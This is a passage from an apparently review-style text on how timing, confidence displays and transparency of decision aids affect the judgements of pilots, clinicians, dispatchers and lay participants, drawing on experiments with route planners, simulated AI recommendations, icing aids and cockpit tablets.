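The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the hardest. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some rose to 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic version proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms. Storms in Texas can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed before the aircraft arrived. A western route was better, although moderate turbulence was forecast near its end.

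Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the eastern route, as did three with the on-request version. One pilot who sketched his own route also chose it. These differences are weaker evidence than Layton and colleagues suggest by emphasising the 40% who accepted the poor proposal. Even if the version of the tool had no effect, two groups of ten would differ by at least as much as one and four about 30% of the time.

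Early advice did not narrow the search on this flight. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five who sketched and three who could request a route, a statistically significant difference. None of the pilots with the automatic version had done so on the first flight. The proposed route ran between two severe storms, which may have made it look doubtful enough for pilots to search for other routes.

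The think-aloud records show how several of them still ended up with the poor route. They drew a western route or had the computer find one, saw turbulence forecast along it, and rejected it for that reason alone. No other plausible option occurred to them, so they accepted the computer's proposal by default, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

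Layton and colleagues attribute these decisions to elimination by aspects, a shortcut in which people reject an option because it fails on one criterion instead of comparing whole options. These pilots' criterion was forecast turbulence, which favoured the computer's route because the computer had searched specifically for a route without any. Its proposal would look good on that measure however risky it was otherwise.

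Unlike the false engine-fire message, this advice did not conflict with the instruments. On the route to San Antonio, the forecast appeared to support the proposal, and the best reason to reject it was the pilots' own knowledge that such forecasts are unreliable. Displaying the advice next to the forecast would not have exposed the conflict between the advice and what the pilots knew.

Some pilots who planned without advice also chose poor routes. The pilot who drew the eastern route himself had picked waypoints one at a time to avoid the nearest storm, and never compared east with west. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another pilot sketched a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

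On the fourth flight, with a single isolated storm, there were few routes to consider and the versions made little difference. The pilots disagreed mainly about whether a wider margin from the storm was worth an extra three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel.

The research group later extended the work to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results from these dispatchers and 30 pilots. A brittle aid performs well in the situations its designers anticipated but can fail badly in others. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Smith found that a recommendation early in the person's own evaluation affected how that person assessed the situation and weighed the alternatives. This weakens the safeguard, because the advice has already influenced the person who is supposed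 to catch its mistakes.

Layton and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that the computer find the best route in each direction and leave the choice to the pilot. This would help a pilot who has failed to think of a western route, and it would encourage pilots to compare routes. But pilots might then consider only the routes on the screen, and miss a better one or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

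### Recommendations that arrive after the evidence

In a more recent experiment, the recommendation came last. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues recruited 35 trauma-trained surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US hospital systems. Each judged 12 online vignettes based on the records of injured children, deciding whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which a statistical model rated the child's risk of needing one of these treatments at or near medium.

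In each vignette, a voice presented the ambulance report and then the examination findings, which took about a minute and a half. Clinicians could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the voice stopped. They received three kinds of support:

| Support | Vignettes | What the clinician saw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The patient's vital signs on a monitor |
| Organised information | 3 | The monitor and a display that collected the findings as the voice gave them, and marked abnormal or changing vital signs |
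| Information and recommendations | 6 | The same display, with a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had stopped |

The researchers simulated the AI system to control its accuracy. Of the 12 recommendations each clinician was due to receive, nine were right and three were wrong. The clinicians knew the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

One clinician had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by the other 34. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without support and about two-thirds of the time with recommendations. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Accuracy with organised information alone did not differ significantly from accuracy with no support or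 with both information and recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues found no difference in how long clinicians took to decide.

The recommendations probably do not account for all of the improvement, because clinicians settled most of their answers while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendations appeared. Of these early answers, 64% were right in vignettes with recommendations, compared with 55% in vignettes with organised information alone, even though the two displays were identical until the voice stopped. The recommendations could hardly have improved these answers, unless clinicians thought harder because they expected advice. Chance, or differences between the vignettes, may have contributed to the gap.

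### Right and wrong recommendations

In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. The results for the others depended on whether it was right:

| Decisions in which the recommendation appeared | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 203 | 71 |
| Final answer right | 132 (65%) | 36 (51%) |
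| Final answer wrong | 69 (34%) | 34 (48%) |
| No answer in time | 2 | 1 |

Clinicians ended up agreeing with almost half of the wrong recommendations they saw, but this exaggerates the harm, because in 26 of the 34 cases of agreement the clinician had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared. In six, the clinician first answered after seeing the advice, and in only two did the clinician abandon a correct answer. Across all 408 decisions, Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

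Answering before they saw the advice protected clinicians from nearly all the wrong recommendations, but they also kept most of their own wrong answers when the recommendation was right. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer, clinicians gave up the answer in 2 of 31 decisions, or about 6%. When a right recommendation contradicted a wrong answer, they corrected it in 15 of 66 decisions, or about 23%, and kept the wrong answer in the other 51.

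Clinicians who had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared gave six right answers and six wrong ones. This might mean undecided people are easier to mislead, but 12 decisions are too few to establish it, and clinicians may have left the harder cases until last. Mastrianni and colleagues also list 15 decisions in which clinicians switched to a wrong answer after a right recommendation. This surprising figure may be a mistake, because their breakdown of the 69 wrong answers adds up to only 66.

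In the debriefing, 18 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found even wrong advice useful because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident worried that they would be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. Others feared legal consequences if they rejected a recommendation and the patient did badly. An anonymous online test carries no such risk, so clinicians might follow wrong advice more often in a hospital than they did in this test.

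### Commenting on the operator's answer

A critiquing system, or critic, gives feedback on an answer the operator has already worked out. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) explains that a conventional expert system receives a description of the problem and produces its own solution, while a critic also receives the person's solution and comments on it. At the tank, the operator would enter "gauge correct, leave the valve open", and the program would reply that the flow figures indicate a level of 95%.

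Some critiquing programs work out their own solution and compare it with the person's, while others check the person's solution for faults. Checking for faults can be useful even when the program lacks the information to solve the whole problem. A flight-planning program that could not find a good route through scattered storms could still warn a pilot that his chosen route passed close to one. Layton and colleagues suggested a similar warning for routes near developing storms.

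Operators who have worked out their own answer can use it to judge a critic's comments. They also have to do all the work themselves, which is where the pilots who sketched had trouble. A critic could have warned the pilots who went south on the second flight about the headwinds, but they would then have needed time to plan again. If the operator and the critic both miss the same danger, no warning appears, and the operator may take that as approval.

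Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, tested critiquing software with 32 certified medical technologists, who had to identify antibodies in a patient's blood. The journal's website gives the year as 2020, but the study dates from the 1990s. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis when asked, and the other monitored the technologists as they did the whole analysis and commented on their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed steps than with the one that commented.

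This result favours critiquing, but Guerlain and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study, and they compared the two versions with each other, not with unaided work. The versions also differed in more than the timing of advice, because the software that completed steps took over part of the reasoning. The technologists may have made more errors with it because they had not done those steps themselves.

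People also have to be willing to accept criticism. Irandoust cites the view that a computer's criticism may be easier to tolerate than a colleague's because it stays private. Some physicians who helped Mastrianni and colleagues design their display wanted the whole trauma team to see it, so that everyone would share the same understanding of the patient. If that display also showed criticism of the team leader's decisions, the whole team would see it.

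### Requiring a first answer

In a judgement-first procedure, the aid gives its advice only after the person has given a provisional answer. The advice does not depend on that answer, so the aid does not have to analyse the person's reasoning as a critic might, and hospitals could add this step to an existing diagnostic system fairly easily.

The main drawback is that people reject more good advice. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, earlier experiments found that delaying the advice or asking for a provisional decision first can make people less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Users in clinical and other settings also found such systems less useful. In another study, ophthalmologists disliked similar extra steps, such as having to justify certain decisions, because they added work.

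Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how good the aid is. Take an operator who is right 56% of the time on his own, like the clinicians without support, and who responds to contrary advice as the clinicians did once they had answered. Assume also that his errors and the aid's are independent. The last column shows what would happen if he simply did what the aid recommended:

| Aid's accuracy | Operator judges first, then sees the advice | Operator always follows the advice |
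|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% right | 75% right |
| 50% | 59% right | 50% right |

Judging first gives up much of the benefit of a good aid, but it prevents a poor one from making the operator's decisions worse. That protection matters most when nobody knows how accurate the aid will be in an unfamiliar situation, as with the route to San Antonio. The calculation is based on fewer than 100 decisions, and real operators would fall somewhere between the two columns.

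Time pressure complicates the choice of when to give advice, because people who are short of time tend to stay with whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe experiments on this with people who were not experts in their tasks. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw a prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In another, by Cao, Gomez and Huang, participants gave an initial answer before seeing the advice, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the advice.

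In the third experiment, Swaroop and colleagues compared showing participants advice before and after they gave an initial answer. Under time pressure, participants who saw the advice first responded faster and about as accurately. This supports giving advice early when delay is dangerous, provided the aid is reliable.

Emergencies also raise the problem of when to ask for the first answer. In the trauma vignettes, clinicians gave about half of their first answers after hearing the vital signs but before the examination findings. Requiring an answer at that stage would commit them to a judgement based on partial evidence, and they might then be reluctant to change it. If the system waited for the full examination, it could base its advice on more information, but by then a team might already be preparing a transfusion that the child did not need.

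## Showing the aid's confidence or its reasons

When a team cannot wait for more evidence, the aid has to give its advice early, and the designer can only help the operator judge whether to trust it. The designer can have the aid state its confidence or show its reasons. If the program at the tank reports an overflow "with 60% confidence", the operator knows to be careful but not what might be wrong. From the flow figures behind the diagnosis, the operator might notice that the outflow meter reads zero while the pumps downstream are running, but only by checking them.

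Confidence displays helped instructor pilots in a simulator but had no measurable effect on students. Showing reasons did help students, though mostly to accept good advice rather than to catch bad advice.

### Ice that pilots cannot see

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail reduces lift and makes the aircraft harder to control. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied to a survey relied mainly on visual checks to detect and diagnose ice. But pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit, cannot see much of the aircraft at night, and usually look for ice only when they already suspect it. Ice thickness is also a poor guide to how badly the aircraft will fly, because the ice's shape and position matter too.

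Bragg and colleagues were developing an aid that infers icing from the way the aircraft flies. It uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network takes in measurements such as speed, angle of attack and control positions, along with the values expected of an ice-free aircraft, and estimates how severely ice is affecting the flight.

Such an aid can present its conclusion in two ways. A status display reports the condition, such as ice on the tail, and leaves the pilot to choose the response. A command display recommends the response, so the pilot doesn't have to work it out from the diagnosis. The flight director bars on Air France 447 were a command display.

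A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none because wing and tail icing require opposite responses. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls back on the controls to recover from a tail stall.

### Reporting the ice or commanding a response

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two kinds of display in a study of 27 pilots. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft picked up ice. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

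This is the icing experiment that Manzey and colleagues cited. The aid helped pilots when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

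A pilott who reads "tail ice" still has to recall what tail ice does to an aircraft and choose a response, and may then notice that the aircraft is not behaving that way. A pilot who reads a recommended power setting has less reason to think about the diagnosis. The experiment's results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. The results show that status displays reduce the harm from wrong advice but do not eliminate it, since a status display also presents the aid's conclusion without the measurements behind it.

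The effect of familiarity is a problem for designers because pilots most need an aid in unfamiliar conditions, where they are also least able to recognise bad advice.

### A running display of confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, kept the icing task but changed what pilots knew about the aid's reliability. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Half knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other half also had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current performance. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, describes this display as a line graph of present and past confidence.

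Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price reports that pilots without the graph made about twice as many errors. Pilots with the graph were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working.

These reversals show that pilots can correct a commission error. If a pilot has followed a diagnosis of wing ice and the aircraft is still sinking, the diagnosis may be right and the response too weak, or the ice may be on the tail and the response may be making things worse. Low confidence from the aid makes the second explanation more plausible, which gives the pilot a reason to try the opposite response while there is still enough height to recover.

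The graph also encouraged a crude habit of rejecting all low-confidence advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that many of the pilots said they always did this. The aid was right 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so these pilots rejected some good advice.

McGuirl and Sarter also tested whether the graph took attention away from other duties. One piece of equipment failed in each session, and no pilot in either group noticed. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price objects that the test could not have detected a burden, because pilots who already miss every failure can't get any worse. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it shows that the graph improved pilots' use of this aid but not whether the aid itself helped them.

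### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

The best evidence on showing reasons comes from a simulated task at the University of Western Australia, in which participants choose one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. A map shows each vehicle's route, travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Lower numbers are better, and the weight of each number varies by mission. If the weights are 80%, 10% and 10%, the participant needs to compare only one number, but weights of 45%, 45% and 10% require more thought. The map also shows symbols for conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's numbers if they are on its route.

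An aid called the Recommender uses the same information to propose the vehicle it calculates to be better as Plan A. The participant either accepts Plan A or chooses the other vehicle, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. The aid makes mistakes by overlooking a condition or getting its effect wrong, for example by adding 10 minutes to a travel time when the map shows a delay of 14.

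The researchers built three displays of the aid's reasoning:

| Display | What participants saw of the aid's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Weights | How heavily the aid counted travel time, fuel and detection |
| Scores | The weights, plus the aid's final score for each vehicle on each measure |
| Full calculation | The scores, plus the conditions the aid had included and the amount it added or subtracted for each |

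When participants were shown the aid's full calculation, they could spot an overlooked condition by a missing symbol above a bar on a graph, and a miscalculated one by a number that didn't match the map. They could always see the map, so they could find every mistake without seeing the aid's reasoning, but they had to redo the calculation.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared the scores with the full calculation. Their 193 participants, students and members of the public, each completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. A year later, Tatasciore and colleagues compared the weights with the full calculation. Their 131 undergraduates completed 100 missions with each display, using an aid that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of them, a label also showed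 the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

### More good plans accepted, no more bad ones caught

In the 2024 experiment, students did better with the full calculation on almost every measure:

| Average per student | Weights | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice not accepted | 14% | 9% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
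| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The improvement came from students accepting more of the good advice. They still followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, although the mistake was now visible on the display. By a standard measure of bias, they also became more inclined to agree with the aid, and Tatasciore and colleagues warn that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. Their figures give little reason to worry, because that measure rises whenever people accept more good advice and the same amount of bad advice. But they also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected fewer wrong recommendations.

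Gegoff and colleagues found a similar pattern. Participants who saw the full calculation made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for those who saw only the scores, and rated their workload slightly lower. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations.

Gegoff and colleagues also asked whether transparency prevents people from giving up on a mediocre aid. Participants chose a plan and judged whether the aid's information was accurate. When Plan A was the better plan, they scored a "hit" only if they got both answers right. Participants who saw only the scores had fewer hits when the aid was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. For those who saw the full calculation, the aid's reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency stopped participants from rejecting good advice, which people usually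 do when an aid is unreliable. The scoring makes this less certain, because a participant who chose the right plan but wrongly doubted the aid's figures did not score a hit. Some participants may therefore have missed hits because they misjudged the figures, not because they rejected the plan.

When shown the full calculation, participants rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. This may be because people look less closely at the reasoning of an aid that is usually right, but the evidence is thin. Gegoff and colleagues report a significance level of 2%, which corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 4%. The broader test of whether the effect of reliability differed between the two displays was not significant. The 90% reliable aid also made at most 12 mistakes per participant, so each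 participant's rejection rate for it rests on few decisions.

Neither experiment recorded where participants looked. Those who accepted a wrong plan may have ignored the calculation, or they may have looked at it without noticing the mistake, like the students in the life-support simulator who opened the right readings and still followed the aid. The full display may also have made some wrong plans more convincing. For each measure, it outlined in green the vehicle the aid had scored better, whether or not the score was right.

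### Why confidence helped the pilots but not the students

In the 2024 experiment, students who saw the aid's confidence did no better overall than those who did not. Those who saw it accepted 89% of correct advice, compared with 88% for the others, and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 73%. Seeing the aid's confidence made no significant difference to speed, workload or trust.

They did pay attention to it. The aid was "highly confident" in half of its recommendations and "somewhat confident" in the other half, and the students had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The aid was in fact right at exactly those rates:

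| Students who saw the confidence label | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice not accepted | 9% | 13% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |

The weaker label made students more willing to reject both good and bad advice. They also spent longer on it and rated the work as harder.

Tatasciore and colleagues think that the main reason for the difference from the icing study is how often low-confidence advice was right. It was right 60% of the time in the vehicle task but only 25% of the time in the icing task. Suppose an operator has no other evidence and only two options, and that half of the advice comes with high confidence:

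| | Icing task: right 89% or 25% of the time | Vehicle task: right 90% or 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 57% right | 75% right |
| Accept high-confidence advice, reject the rest | 82% right | 65% right |

When the icing aid showed low confidence, the opposite of its advice was usually right, so the pilots' crude habit worked well. With the vehicle aid, the same habit would have left students worse off than accepting all the advice. The first column exaggerates the pilots' gain, because the icing aid was right 70% of the time overall and so must have given good advice more often than an even split allows. But even if only 30% of its recommendations had been the kind that were right 25% of the time, rejecting those would have raised accuracy from about 70% to about 85%.

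A label that means "right 60% of the time" can still be useful if people use it to decide when to check. In the training missions, students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time without the aid. If they had accepted all the high-confidence advice, which was right 90% of the time, and worked out the rest themselves as accurately as in training, they would have been right about 86% or 87% of the time. That is as good as students did with the full calculation and no label.

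With the weights display, students who saw the label were right only about 83% of the time. In a typical block, they failed to accept about five of the 45 correct high-confidence recommendations and caught about three of the five wrong ones. They would have done slightly better by accepting all 50. Checking helped on the 50 lower-confidence recommendations, where they were right about 40 times, compared with 30 if they had accepted them all. But students without the label evidently checked these missions too, since they did almost as well overall.

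The students had time to check everything because they had up to 25 seconds per mission and nothing else to do, while the pilots were flying an aircraft. A label that directs attention is more useful when people have less attention to spare. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in support, in which people with a second task did better with alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" than with a simple alarm. Confidence ratings did not help in Bartlett and McCarley's study, where people had only one task, judging whether orange or blue dots were more numerous.

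The pilots could also change their minds as they saw how the aircraft responded, and could combine this with the aid's confidence. The students made a single choice and learned the result afterwards. Expertise may also have mattered, but no experiment has separated it from these differences.

Price's own experiment adds to the doubts about confidence displays for lay people. Participants chose a prescription drug plan using an aid that showed its confidence in several forms, including facial expressions. None of the forms improved trust or decisions compared with no confidence display. Choosing a plan already means comparing many features, so the display may have just added one more thing to consider. Price concludes that designers should test a confidence display against having none before investing in one.

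### Where the confidence figure comes from

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled how often the aid was right at each level of confidence. A real aid has to estimate its own chance of error, and that estimate may leave out the same things as its advice. Price gives the example of a satellite navigation system that bases its confidence on the number of satellites in view, the signal strength and the age of its maps. It would report high confidence on a road that had closed that morning.

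The icing aid could fail in the same way. Bragg and colleagues found that long waves of rising and sinking air, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, can reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does. A network trained without examples of such waves could diagnose them as ice with high confidence. A pilot who had learned to trust the graph would be less likely to question the diagnosis than a pilot who knew only that the aid was wrong 30% of the time.

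The vehicle experiment was also artificial in that the researchers assigned the confidence labels at random within the correct and the incorrect recommendations, so low-confidence missions were no more complicated than the others and looked no different apart from the label. In practice, an aid's confidence would usually drop for a reason, such as a failed sensor or an unfamiliar situation, and the operator could look for that reason on the display. The random assignment may help explain why Tatasciore and colleagues found no extra benefit from combining the label with the full calculation. They had expected low confidence to prompt students to study the aid's reasoning, but the label's benefits and harms were much the same with either display.

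A reason can be more useful than a number even when both are accurate. The tank operator who reads "no signal from the outflow meter" knows to look at that meter, while "Confidence 60%" gives him nothing to check. Similarly, when an AI system merges several sources into one answer, a single confidence figure does not show which source is weak.

### Seeing the conditions for a Mars landing

The full calculation in the vehicle task showed how the aid had used the evidence. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) varied whether people could see some of the evidence. Its participants, US adults recruited online, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten missions, they decided whether to land a probe or abort, with no time limit.

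About two-thirds of the participants first looked at the conditions around the landing: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of them also answered a question about each condition. The remaining third skipped this step. Everyone then saw six charts of the planned descent, including its speed and heating, and made a first decision. An "AI Mission Computer" then displayed its own verdict, and the participant made a final decision.

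In one experiment with 90 participants, the computer's verdict was always right. People who had not seen the conditions agreed with it less often at first, but many then changed their minds, and all the groups eventually agreed with it about 90% of the time. A designer who tested only this version could conclude that showing the conditions is not worth the effort.

In the other experiment, with 90 other people, the computer was right in only 60% of missions. It failed in particular weather conditions, which participants did not know beforehand. Those who had seen the conditions agreed with its wrong verdicts significantly less often. Their agreement with its right verdicts tended to increase, and their overall rate of agreement did not differ significantly. Seeing the conditions therefore seems to have made participants more selective rather than more suspicious of the computer in general.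 Trust ratings did not differ significantly either.

Even the participants who knew most about the conditions accepted about 40% of the wrong verdicts. All of them had made a first decision before they saw the verdict, which should already have given them some protection.

A flaw in the experiment makes it hard to credit the whole improvement to the evidence. After participants had judged whether the conditions were safe, the computer displayed its own assessment of them, which was always correct. Participants who skipped the conditions never saw that assessment. If the computer rated the conditions as risky and then recommended landing, the conflict could have shown participants that the recommendation was wrong. The improvement may have come from seeing the weather, seeing this conflict, or both.

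Participants who saw the conditions on the Mars screens reported significantly more effort and mental demand, whereas the vehicle students found their task easier with the full calculation. This is probably because the vehicle display did sums that students would otherwise have done themselves, while the Mars screens gave people more to read and judge. Designers can expect showing a calculation to reduce the operator's workload, but having the operator check it independently may add work.

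### Beyond students and online volunteers

Earlier research supports the main result of the vehicle experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) on transparency and situation awareness, which indicate that transparent displays can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload. The vehicle experiments did not measure situation awareness directly. The closest measure was Gegoff and colleagues' question about whether the aid's information was accurate, which resembles a test of understanding, Endsley's second level of situation awareness.

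Tatasciore and colleagues report that studies with experts in more realistic simulations, including ship navigation and nuclear plant control, have also generally found that transparency improves performance. Experts in these settings often supervise automation that is already acting and step in only if something goes wrong, so they need to know what it is about to do as well as why it recommends a choice. Tatasciore and colleagues advise particular care in ship navigation and other work where decisions are urgent, because an officer studying the automation's reasons still has to watch the other ships.

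## Merged or separate sources in Boeing 737 cockpits and in AI advice

The vehicle and Mars displays showed operators more about a single aid. Operators often have several sources on the same question, and a designer can keep them separate or combine them, either by showing each source's value on one screen or by calculating a single answer from them. Both ways of combining sources save the operator some searching. But when sources share a screen, operators may lose track of provenance, meaning which source a value came from and how reliable that source is. A single calculated answer also hides any conflict between its inputs.

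Studies of airline pilots have dealt mainly with shared screens. The experiments on calculated answers used AI advice and participants recruited online.

### Tablets next to certified instruments

Many airline pilots use an electronic flight bag, usually a tablet, which replaces paper charts and manuals and can display traffic and restricted airspace. Regulators certify the software that runs the panel's instruments to a standard that depends on its function. They do not certify tablet applications this way because they consider the effects of a failure minor or nonexistent.

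*Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope with Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2020) describes simulator scenarios in which the tablet conflicts with another source. In one, the tablet shows the aircraft slightly off its route while the navigation display in the panel shows it on course. The aircraft is in cloud and out of radar range, so the pilot can't resolve the conflict by looking outside or asking a controller. In another, the tablet shows a temporary flight restriction ahead, but the controller reports none.

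*Pilot Perceptions on the Integration of Electronic Flight Bag Information* (Yeh, Jaworski and Chase, 2019) quotes FAA guidance from 2017 that addressed such conflicts. A tablet could show the aircraft's position in flight only if an installed display showed it too. Pilots had to steer by the installed displays and be able to resolve any conflict with the tablet. They could therefore see both sources, but the installed displays took precedence. A newer edition, the FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), covers both portable devices and installed equipment.

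### Which source pilots trust and which they act on

Carroll, Wilt and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Pilot Decision Making in Information-Rich Cockpits*, interviewed 13 pilots, seven of them from airlines. Nine said yes when asked whether they had ever met conflicting information, but all 13 could describe a conflict when asked specifically about weather, traffic and navigation. The researchers concluded that pilots are so used to weighing imperfect sources that they don't regard a conflict as a problem.

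Ten pilots reported weather conflicts, ten reported traffic conflicts and two reported navigation conflicts. In weather conflicts, the aircraft's own radar usually differed from another source, such as a controller or the picture from ground-based radar, and pilots mostly trusted their own radar. This is reasonable because the ground-based picture updates slowly. *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021) gives the example of rain that the picture shows well to the left of the route but that may now be straight ahead.

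Conflicting information about traffic came most often from TCAS and a controller, and pilots trusted the two equally. The rule that gives TCAS priority applies only to its commands, so it doesn't help a pilot decide which source is right about the other aircraft's position.

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021) reports a later, larger survey of 108 airline, corporate and private pilots. The pilots most often reported conflicts in weather information, typically between a certified source in the panel and a tablet application. Most trusted the certified source, citing its accuracy, reliability and recency, and their knowledge of how it worked. Most also acted on it, saying that they trusted it, that their training and rules called for using it, and that it showed the more hazardous situation.

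A pilot could trust one source more while the other indicated greater danger, and the interviews suggest that danger often influences pilots more than trust does. Pilots gave "the source indicated a more hazardous situation" as a reason for acting 16 times and trust in the source only eight times. The researchers label these figures as numbers of pilots, but there were only 13 pilots, so they probably counted the reasons separately for each conflict.

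Pilots can sensibly act on a source they trust less when an unnecessary manoeuvre is far less harmful than ignoring a real danger, as with a collision alert. A pilot's choice in a conflict is therefore poor evidence of which source that pilot believes. Both studies also rely on conflicts that pilots noticed and remembered, so the number they missed cannot be determined from either study.

### Moving tablet information into the panel

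In a simulator study, researchers can count missed conflicts because they know when they created one. Carroll, Rebensky and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Uncertified Information from the Electronic Flight Bag into the Aircraft Panel*, tested Boeing 737 pilots and varied how far the panel incorporated information from the tablet. Pilots were more likely to detect and investigate conflicts with approved sources when this information was more integrated.

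*Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information* (Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the same study and describes its design. Thirty-five pilots, with an average of 13,897 flight hours, each flew six short scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the tablet conflicted with the navigation display or with a controller played by one of the researchers. Two of the pilots' comments afterwards mentioned that the tablet was out of their line of sight. This offers a simple reason why integration helped, since pilots compare two displays more easily when both are in front of them.

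The improvement is in detecting and investigating conflicts. A pilot who does both can still choose the wrong source, especially if he has forgotten which display is certified.

Yeh and colleagues looked at this risk with 13 two-pilot crews in a simulator that behaved like a Boeing 737. The crews flew eight departures and approaches with an uncertified electronic chart. The chart always appeared on a tablet at the side, and in half of the flights it also appeared on the front panel, next to the approved navigation display, under a blue header labelled "EFB". The researchers had told the crews that the chart was no more accurate on the front panel and that they should not navigate by it.

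Pilots found the chart easier to use on the front panel, and several looked at it "a lot more" there. One captain had never looked at it on the side tablet. But to make room for it, the researchers had to shrink the navigation display and move it next to the primary flight display. Pilots disliked this, and one said, "I'm lost without the map here."

The header was a weak reminder of where the chart came from. At the end of the session, ten of the 13 crews remembered what it meant, but only seven correctly thought that it had been on the screen throughout. Four crews thought it had not, and one captain "didn't see it once". A briefing had pointed the header out to them within the previous three hours or so, whereas airline crews would fly with it for years.

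Yeh and colleagues suspect that pilots stopped noticing the header because it never changed. The word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment with students had the same weakness, since it accompanied every directive. A label that appeared or changed colour only when the chart and the navigation display differed might attract more attention. Yeh and colleagues did not test such a label, which would require software to compare the two.

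The researchers planned no conflicts, but a faulty positioning device caused some. The chart sometimes showed the aircraft in the wrong place, and only some crews mentioned this when asked about errors. One pilot said that "obviously we will trust the ND", meaning the navigation display. This pilot knew which source had priority, but knowing this could not help crews who missed the error.

### How the Boeing 737 pilots handled a conflict

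Pittorie and colleagues built a model of these decisions from 62 conflicts that 25 of the pilots had met. The conflicts concerned restricted airspace or other aircraft. The researchers left out the navigation scenarios because some data were missing and because the lower risk had produced a different response. Their model has three stages:

| Stage | What the pilot does | If the pilot cannot do this |
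|---|---|---|
| Detection | Uses both sources and notices that they differ | Acts on the primary source, such as the panel display |
| Sense making | Gathers more information to work out which source is right and why they differ | Decides without understanding the conflict |
| Decide and act | Weighs the danger that each source shows, the rules, and trust in each source | |

At the last stage, pilots typically act on the source that shows the greater threat to life. They also consider whether acting on a source would break a regulation or company procedure. If they still can't choose between the sources, they act on the one they trust more.

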